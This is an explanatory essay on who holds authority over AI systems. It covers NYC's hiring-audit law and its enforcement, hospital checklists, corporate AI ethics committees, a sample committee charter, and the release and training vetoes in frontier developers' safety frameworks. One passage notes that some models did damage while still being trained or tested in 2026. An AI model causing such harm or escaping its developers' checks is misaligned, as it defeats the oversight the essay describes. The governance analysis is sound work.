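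An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good loan officers or how it treats older or disabled applicants. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the lender could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.5, and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Somebody has to decide whether a bad result is a reason to drop the tool, and the law does not require the employer to appoint anyone to make that decision.

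### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's AI hiring rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

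If the lender now combines the tool's score with a CV rating and a work sample, and gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and the other two 30 per cent each, the law applies. A rival buys the same tool but gives the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each. It needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. An applicant could get the same score at both companies but have the law's protection at only one. Whoever sets the weights in a personnel department also determines whether the checklist applies, perhaps without realising it.

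For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit report.

These figures do not show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have concluded that the law did not cover its tool, might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or might have published the report somewhere the students did not look. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and "null compliance" is the study's term for that uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell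 University graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff, for example.

Only 9 of 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers may have been selective about what they published. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts are consistent with selective publication, though they are the auditors' impressions rather than a count.

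Employers had a financial reason not to publish their impact ratios. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the ratios as evidence could cost more. This reason may have weakened since. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing against enforcement based on disparate impact, the kind of unequal outcome that an impact ratio measures. Private lawsuits would remain a risk.

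### How the city enforced the law

An employer's view of whether it falls within the scope of Local Law 144 would matter less if someone regularly challenged it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, is responsible for doing that. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task when the law passed, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

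The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the low number of complaints may not mean that employers were behaving well. In one test, the caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would also struggle to know that they had grounds for a complaint, since they cannot see how an employer weights a score.

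The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. Several of these may concern the same company. The department had a checklist for such reviews, a formal "Enforcement Workbook", but had not used it or consulted the city's technology office.

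*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the department's reply to the audit. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had identified. *Null Compliance* had described the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them, which would make the weak enforcement partly a choice.

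Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a research division for data-heavy investigations. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department that could receive complaints and recommend action but not impose fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change Local Law 144.

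### Two checklists in medicine

Nobody in New York's scheme has the power to stop a hiring round on the spot because the audit is missing. Hospitals have more experience with that kind of power. Two of their best-known checklists had very different results, and they differed partly in how firmly staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step.

The catheter checklist began at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors in intensive care often place a catheter, a thin tube, in one of a patient's large veins, and bacteria can enter the blood that way. The checklist covered precautions such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with an antiseptic. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who broke the guidelines, as Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues describe in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (2004). Pronovost and colleagues then took the programme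 to Michigan, where staff stopped doctors who skipped a precaution, except in emergencies. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006) reports the results.

Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist, which teams go through before, during and after an operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) measured what followed.

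| | Michigan catheter checklist | Ontario surgical checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 intensive care units that chose to join | 101 hospitals under a provincial mandate |
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Follow-up | Up to 18 months | Three months |
| Amount of data | 375,757 days of catheter use | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
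| Main outcome | Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days fell from 7.7 to 1.4 | Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, not a statistically significant change |

The Ontario estimate is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so it does not prove that the surgical checklist was useless. If the small drop in mortality was real, it came to roughly 64 fewer deaths in three months. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

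The authority to stop a procedure is a plausible reason for the difference. A doctor who forgets to wash his hands has to go back and do it if a nurse can halt the procedure, but faces little consequence if she can only leave a box empty. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for the study's result was that staff had not really used the checklist. Hospitals had reported using it in more than nine out of ten operations, but if Leape was right, those reports mainly showed that someone had ticked the boxes.

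The comparison can't settle the matter, though, because too much else differed. Michigan's units volunteered, and they received training, a cart stocked with the right supplies and regular feedback on their infection rates. Infections follow closely from the steps on the catheter checklist, whereas patients die after surgery for many reasons that no checklist addresses. Three months is also a short time to change how surgical teams work.

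Other studies weaken the case further. At Johns Hopkins, infections in the unit with the programme fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero between 1998 and 2002, but they also fell from 5.7 to 1.6 in a comparison unit without it. Infections also dropped when English hospitals copied the Michigan programme, but *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) describes this as probably part of a wider trend. Surgical checklists have also done better elsewhere. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths in eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the checklist was introduced.

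On paper, the surgical checklist also allowed someone to stop the team. The World Health Organization's manual for the original version tells the person running the checklist to hold the team back until it has completed each step, and warns that this may irritate colleagues. The difference between Michigan and Ontario may therefore have depended less on who had permission to stop than on whether senior people backed those who had it. A better test would give the same checklist to many units and let nurses stop the procedure in a randomly chosen half.

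The lender faces a similar choice with its release checklist. Suppose an engineer is about to switch on a new version of the model and finds no fairness test on file. If she can only record the gap, the release may go ahead without the test. If she may refuse, her manager has to produce the test or openly overrule her.

### Why a blank entry is useful

A checklist can be worth having even if it gives nobody the power to order a stop, because it makes a company write down who is responsible for what. Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a written list of roles, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes one among the documents a company needs for certification. The company must also produce a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out any of the standard's own. One of the standard's controls is the allocation of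 roles and responsibilities, so a company that leaves it out has to give a reason, which an auditor can challenge.

A direct question can also expose an unnoticed gap. TetraLogical's *Is your board getting AI accessibility governance right?* (2026) suggests that boards ask who is accountable for whether disabled people can use the company's AI. The consultancy says many companies have one executive for accessibility and another for AI, and each may assume that the other has dealt with the issue. Its recommended answer assigns responsibility almost fully: the company records any remaining risk, the AI executive accepts responsibility for it, and the board can see the decision. The post gives no figures on how often the gap occurs, and TetraLogical sells advice on the subject, but any company can easily ask the question.

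Outsiders can also count missing entries. The Australian auditor could count the tax office's unfinished ethics assessments only because the office had an assessment to finish. *Null Compliance* criticizes New York's law but makes a similar case for it, arguing that the law is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though this is a single self-report. The study also cautions that dropping the tools might not reduce discrimination, since human recruiters can be biased too.

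A blank on a checklist is informative only if everyone knows that the item applies. In New York, a missing audit is hard to interpret because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. *Null Compliance* proposes that the law should cover any tool that assigns job seekers a simplified score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it, and that employers should file their audits in one public place.

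The lender can adopt the same rule without waiting for a law. It could list every model that scores a person, whatever weight the score carries, and require an entry for who may change the model's settings and who may suspend it. The lender would still have to choose between the head of credit risk and the compliance officer if both wanted the job, but a blank entry would then mean only that it had not chosen anyone.

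## What an oversight committee settles and what it leaves open

The lender could try to avoid choosing between the head of credit risk and the compliance officer by putting both on a committee, where they could argue with engineers and lawyers present. Whether the argument ends in a binding decision depends on the committee's charter, which sets out its members, duties and powers.

### Six powers a charter can give

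The table takes six powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, and applies each to a proposal to raise the lender's cut-off.

| Power | What the committee may do | What the head of credit risk may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Read the figures she sends | Raise the cut-off without hearing from the committee |
| Advise | Recommend for or against the change | Raise it against the advice |
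| Review | Demand the test results, question her and record its findings | Raise it once she has answered |
| Approve | Accept or reject the change beforehand | Propose the change, but not make it without a yes |
| Veto | Block the change even if the chief executive has agreed to it | Make the change if the committee does not object |
| Stop | Suspend the new cut-off, or the whole model, while it is in use | Ask for a restart |

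None of the first three powers gives the committee authority to decide. A committee that only advises may still be influential if managers usually follow its advice, but they can stop at any time. A review committee that can question the head of credit risk and judge her answers meets part of Bovens's definition of a forum, but it would also need some way to bring about consequences.

Requiring approval transfers the step that Fama and Jensen call ratification to the committee. Analysts still draw up the proposals, so the committee can choose only among the options that reach it. If the committee never considers a proposed change, the change is blocked when the lender needs approval but goes through when the committee has only a veto.

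A committee with one of the stronger powers does not automatically have the others. The lender's committee might approve every release but have no right to suspend a model that starts making errors a month later.

### Boards, managers and outsiders

Board committees consist of company directors. They are well placed to hold managers to account because they can call in senior managers, and the full board can dismiss the chief executive. They are less suited to judging a single AI model. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) points out that directors work part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on what managers show them. She expects AI tools to help by letting directors do more of their own analysis. Few boards have set up a new committee for AI. According to *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026), 17 per cent of boards in the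 S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, have a technology committee. Most companies have added AI to the duties of an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

Management committees are made up of the company's own executives and specialists. They can look at a system before launch and give orders to the people building it. Their members may also have targets that depend on the launch.

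Members of outside advisory boards, such as academics and campaigners, do not work for the company. They cannot give orders to its staff, but their careers do not depend on its managers, and they can resign in public.

The wording of companies' descriptions of these committees varies as much as the membership. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) compares what three large companies told shareholders in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent out before annual meetings. Meta gave a board committee the task of "overseeing" AI development and its risks. Citigroup's Technology Committee "reviews" AI trends and information from management about generative AI. Lockheed Martin's full board kept primary oversight and divided parts of the work among three committees. None of the passages that Wenger quotes gives a committee the right to approve or stop a particular system,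 but some board committees do have such a right. OpenAI, for example, has said that one of its board's committees can delay the release of a model.

TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* describes a management committee at BlackLine, an accounting software company, with members from product, legal, privacy, security and other departments. The committee reportedly has final say on ethical or risk-related issues and can delay, change or halt a deployment. This account relies on BlackLine's head of information security, Jill Knesek, and the article gives no example of a deployment that the committee halted. The committee's final say is also limited to these kinds of issues, so if the sales director calls a disputed launch purely commercial, someone has to decide whether the committee's power applies.

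IBM's AI Ethics Board both advises and decides. Reed explains in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* that the board defines IBM's AI ethics policies and advises on them, and that certain uses of AI need its approval. Each business unit has a "focal point", an employee who assesses proposed uses, deals with the low-risk ones and sends the rest to the board. The board therefore doesn't have to read every proposal, but the focal point's risk rating determines whether it sees a case, so a company that copies the arrangement should consider who may challenge a rating.

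Salesforce's advice to companies considering an AI committee describes a much weaker body. The committee surveys which AI tools staff use and keeps an inventory, while the IT department and business leaders make the final buying decisions. This committee could be the first to notice that a department had bought a risky tool, but it could not prevent the purchase.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced an outside advisory board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) presented it as an addition to the internal process for applying Google's AI Principles. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). It would consider subjects including military uses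 of AI and algorithms that treat groups unequally. According to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), the council was meant to make recommendations.

Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one person had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google wrote in a note added to its announcement that it was ending the council because it could not work as the company wanted "in the current environment".

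The objections were about who sat on the council, and nothing suggests that Google closed it to escape unwelcome advice. But the closure changed nobody's authority. The managers who would have received the council's recommendations had the same decisions to make in April as in February.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an advisory board that lasted for years and sometimes changed what the company did. In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon held the technology back. Members later gave the board some credit for Axon withdrawing a tool that collected social media data.

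The board then spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members wrote that they understood they were "advisory only" and that Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need and began a public report on their deliberations.

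On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a plan, far larger than the pilot, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, supported by AI surveillance. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. Members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and they said the announcement bypassed the company's commitment to consult them. Fortune (2022) reported that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

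Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not, which suggests the drone itself was not everyone's main reason for leaving. In their statement, they also objected to the surveillance and to the way Axon had gone ahead. It is unclear how much the resignations contributed to the halt, because the announcement had already alarmed many people outside the company. By September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported.

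Axon now consults an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 a field test of face recognition with the police in Edmonton, Canada. He called it early-stage research, said the technology had become significantly more accurate, and promised that a person would check every suggested match. He also wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights from" the new council, but did not say whether the council had recommended the test or could have prevented it.

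In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Barry Friedman, a former chair of the old board, said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Alberta's privacy commissioner objected that the Edmonton police had not got approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

Better accuracy could be a sound reason to revisit advice from 2019, but Axon didn't need anyone's consent to follow that advice for six years or to stop following it. The same issue may well return with its next products. In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones, partly so that it can run AI tools that do not exist yet.

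### How many companies disclose a committee

The public knows about Axon's vote because the members wrote about it. For most companies, outsiders have only a line or two in an annual filing to go on. Several organisations have counted these disclosures.

Wenger's figures come from Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote. Niemann (2025), in *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*, reports the accounting firm EY's count for the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) adds that only 80 of them had filed by the cut-off of 31 July 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) also covers thousands of smaller US companies, and its affiliate ISS-Corporate gives a separate figure for the S&P 500.

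The widest survey is *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Its sample was 2,972 companies in several regions, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* gives the survey's figure for oversight.

| Count | Companies | What they disclosed or reported |
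|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% had board-level oversight of AI; about 34% assigned it to a specific committee |
| Niemann | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | 48% cited AI in the board's oversight of risk; about 40% assigned AI to a committee, up from 11% in 2024 |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 22% had board oversight of AI |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 8% (245 companies) had board-level oversight of AI |
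| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 companies worldwide, 2025 | 40% had board or committee oversight of AI |

The largest US companies are much more likely to disclose oversight than smaller ones. The worldwide figure is higher than ISS's, perhaps partly because it also draws on companies' survey answers, which can include arrangements they have never published. The definitions may also differ.

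Disclosing a committee doesn't show that it can decide anything, and a company that discloses nothing may still have a powerful one. The word "oversees" could describe any row in the scale of powers. Niemann found that companies most often assigned AI oversight to the audit committee, but that other committees were more likely to have the duty in their charters. Advisers continue to press boards to do more, for example in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a note on a recent agreement about superintelligence. A more active board might still have no procedure for refusing a release.

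People under pressure may also bypass formal arrangements. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), published in September 2026, covers 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. It reports that 91 per cent were testing or using AI agents, and that 47 per cent of those admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline.

### The problem of many hands

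Suppose the lender's committee has seven members and the power to approve releases. It votes 5–2 for a new version of the model, which then rejects thousands of applicants who would have repaid their loans. Each of the five members in favor can truthfully say that her vote made no difference, because the release would still have passed 4–3 if she had voted against it. The engineer can say that the committee approved his work, and the committee can reply that it relied on his tests.

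The political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the source of the "problem of many hands" that Bovens also discusses. Thompson found two common ways of assigning moral responsibility in such cases inadequate. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may have had little control over what happened. The other is to blame the whole group, which treats the two members who voted no the same as the five who voted yes.

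Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. On that view, the five cannot avoid responsibility by blaming one another. Someone who helps cause a harm does not escape blame merely because others would have caused it anyway, and the fact that someone else made the decision does not always excuse advisers.

This works better as a moral judgement than as a way to run a company. The lender's board could call in all seven members, but each would have only one vote to explain. It could disband the committee, but that would penalise the two who had been right. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Responsible AI Governance Starts With Ownership* recommends giving each use of AI a decision owner before deployment, instead of having a standing committee review every system. Zapier, a workflow software company, has no separate AI ethics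 committee and spreads the work across its leadership, IT, legal and talent development teams, TechTarget reports. Unless a company organised this way also names an owner for each decision, it may involve as many people as a committee would and have no record of a vote.

### What a committee adds

If one person decided alone, it would be easier to know whom to ask, but she might decide worse. The lender's head of credit risk may know little about discrimination law, and the compliance officer may not understand why the model makes errors. A committee can bring both kinds of knowledge into one discussion. This argument is stronger for management committees than for boards. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026,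 but they cited it for only 5 per cent of all their directors.

A committee can also record dissent. Axon's members disclosed that a third of the votes were for the pilot, so outsiders can see that informed people disagreed about it. If the lender records who voted which way and why, it has most of what it needs to apply Thompson's test.

A committee can also protect people who object. An engineer who opposes a launch alone may damage her career, but if a committee refuses the launch, its members share the blame for the delay. This protection depends partly on keeping secret who voted against, which conflicts with holding members to account for their votes. The lender could compromise by recording names and reasons but showing them only to the board. That would shield members from the sales department, though not from directors who wanted the launch.

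There is some evidence that formal review changes decisions. In the EY survey, 92 per cent of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and the reviews then changed deployment decisions, according to Neely. The finding covers all such reviews, not only those by committees, and EY sells assurance services. Still, it suggests that a body with no veto can be useful, provided managers let it see the system before launch.

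### A charter for the lender's committee

The lender can keep the shared discussion and still make one person answer for the outcome if the charter gives the committee the vote and requires the chair to explain the decision. The head of credit risk should not be the chair, since the committee will mostly be judging her proposals. A short charter could answer the five questions like this.

| Question | Entry in the charter |
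|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Releasing or updating any model that scores applicants, accepting a known risk, and any change to the cut-off that alters more than 1,000 results a year |
| Who may make them? | The committee, by a majority of its seven members. Any change that takes the gap in approval rates past ten points also needs the compliance officer's written consent |
| Who may stop or reverse them? | The compliance officer may suspend a model or a setting at any time. Only the committee may restart it |
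| Who settles a disagreement? | The chief executive, in writing, except that only the board's risk committee may overrule the compliance officer |
| Who answers to whom, and with what consequence? | The chair explains each decision to the board's risk committee, which may reverse it and reduce her bonus. Members explain their own recorded votes if the risk committee asks |

Most problems will arise between committee meetings. OneTrust's *Establishing an AI Governance Committee* describes how the company, which sells governance software, handles them. Its executive committee meets quarterly, smaller working groups assess individual uses of AI more often, and members vote electronically when a decision cannot wait.

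If the lender's committee also met quarterly, the model would process about 50,000 applications between meetings. If the gap in approval rates reached 13 points a week after a meeting, waiting for the next one would expose about 46,000 applicants to the faulty setting. An electronic vote that took two working days would cut that to about 1,600, assuming 250 working days a year. But members who vote by email may never hear each other's reasons, and hearing them was a large part of the case for a committee.

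The compliance officer could suspend the model within the hour, but 800 applications would then arrive each working day for four reviewers who normally handle 80 between them. After a week, about 3,600 people would be waiting for an answer. The charter should therefore name a fallback, such as the previous cut-off, so that she can suspend a bad setting without shutting down the lending business. Otherwise, the prospect of such a backlog might make her hesitate to use her power even when she should.

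Some decisions can't wait for the next committee meeting. If the provider sends an urgent security fix, the charter could let the chair and the compliance officer accept it together, but their approval would expire at the next meeting unless the committee confirmed it. Without an expiry date, a temporary approval can become permanent because nobody puts it on the agenda.

The threshold of 1,000 results needs similar care. The head of credit risk could raise the cut-off in six small steps, each altering 1,000 results, and refuse 6,000 more people a year without a vote. To prevent this, the charter could apply the threshold to the total of all changes from the previous twelve months and require the compliance officer to keep the count.

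## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

The lender's committee can refuse an update, but only after the provider has released it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the decision to release one affects every business and person who uses it. It therefore matters a great deal who inside the developer can refuse a release.

Developers usually describe this decision in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing their most capable models and deciding whether to train or release them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These documents combine features of ethics frameworks, compliance checklists and governance committees, since they announce aims, set tests and often assign work to committees.

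### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

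Four groups take part in a release decision:

- **Staff** test the model and report on its capabilities, the planned safeguards and the remaining risk.
- **The Safety Advisory Group**, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend others.
- **The chief executive**, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
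- **The board of directors** can reverse that decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive can decide without it, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". He or his designate also appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

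If the lender copied this arrangement, the head of credit risk would choose the committee that reviews her cut-off, could replace its members after a year and could ignore their advice. The members might still be frank, and a group that isn't responsible for the company's products could not delay one indefinitely. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled the group might have to explain the decision to his staff.

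The board's committee has gained power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported in May 2024 that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its leaders. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist. Peters reported in The Verge that the committee could now delay a launch over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set out terms under which the committee may halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

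Someone who read only the 2025 framework would therefore underestimate the committee's power. But the committee can act in time only if managers tell it about a problem before launch. OpenAI can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI released a second document, written for regulators, called the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Regulators therefore know which company to pursue, but for details of how OpenAI approves a release, the document refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 framework. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or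 a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

### Vetoes over training

A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as several did in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under the guidelines, staff should write a structured argument about a frontier run's risks, backed by evidence, before starting or continuing it. Aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments, called safety cases, and OpenAI said it aspired to match their rigour.

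*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone who did not write the case for the run writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

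To see what individual vetoes change, suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerously flawed run and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound one.

| Rule | Flawed runs blocked | Sound runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 10% |
| Two of the three must object | 50% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three can veto | 87.5% | 27.1% |

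Individual vetoes catch far more flawed runs, but also block more than a quarter of the sound ones. That may be worthwhile if a flawed run could do lasting harm and a blocked sound run is only delayed. The vetoes would help less with real reviewers, who are likely to miss the same flaws because they read the same documents and work for the same chief executive.

On paper, more people inside OpenAI can block a training run than can block a release. But the company was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, and a veto offers less protection if the chief executive can remove someone for using it.

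### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff write a report on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. If they decide to go ahead, they first share the decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

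Requiring approval from two officers is stricter than requiring it from one, if either can refuse. An officer who is junior to the chief executive may find it hard to refuse. Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, has the standing to disagree because he is a co-founder and the chief science officer. But as chief science officer, he also has to advance the research he judges.

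Anthropic introduced an unusual trust in 2023, describing it as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The trustees receive information about a release but do not vote on it. If they objected, they could choose different directors, who could replace the chief executive. That might influence the next release but would probably come too late for the current one. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

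Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. This check matters because the policy changes. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0, which dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. An officer who wanted to refuse could no longer rely on that promise. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful competitors.

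### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 covers models that reach a critical capability level, its term for a capability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google will generally release such a model only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. This approval role gives the body more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The framework lists three councils as examples of such bodies, so outsiders cannot tell which would decide on a given model. Its third version, from September 2025, extended safety case reviews to some large-scale uses inside Google.

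Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, assigns the decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They decide whether to approve a recommendation from staff, who must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Delegation may be sensible for routine releases, but it means that someone several levels below the executives could make the decision.

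| Document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it or learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | The board can reverse it; its Safety and Security Committee sees the process and can halt a release under the Delaware terms |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust learn of it before release; the board can replace the chief executive |
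| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | One of several possible councils | Google's senior management and board have their usual powers |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Microsoft's chief executive and board have their usual powers |

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

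They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It was 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median governance score was 20 per cent, and this 55-point gap was the widest in the study. It suggests that weak governance is not mainly a technical problem, because most of the companies could improve their scores by copying arrangements that other developers had already published.

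The frameworks did comparatively well on having a protocol for deciding whether to release a model, but it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A document can describe tests, thresholds and review meetings in detail and then state only that "the company" will decide. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

Few of the twelve companies had anyone whose main job was to manage these risks. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent each, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

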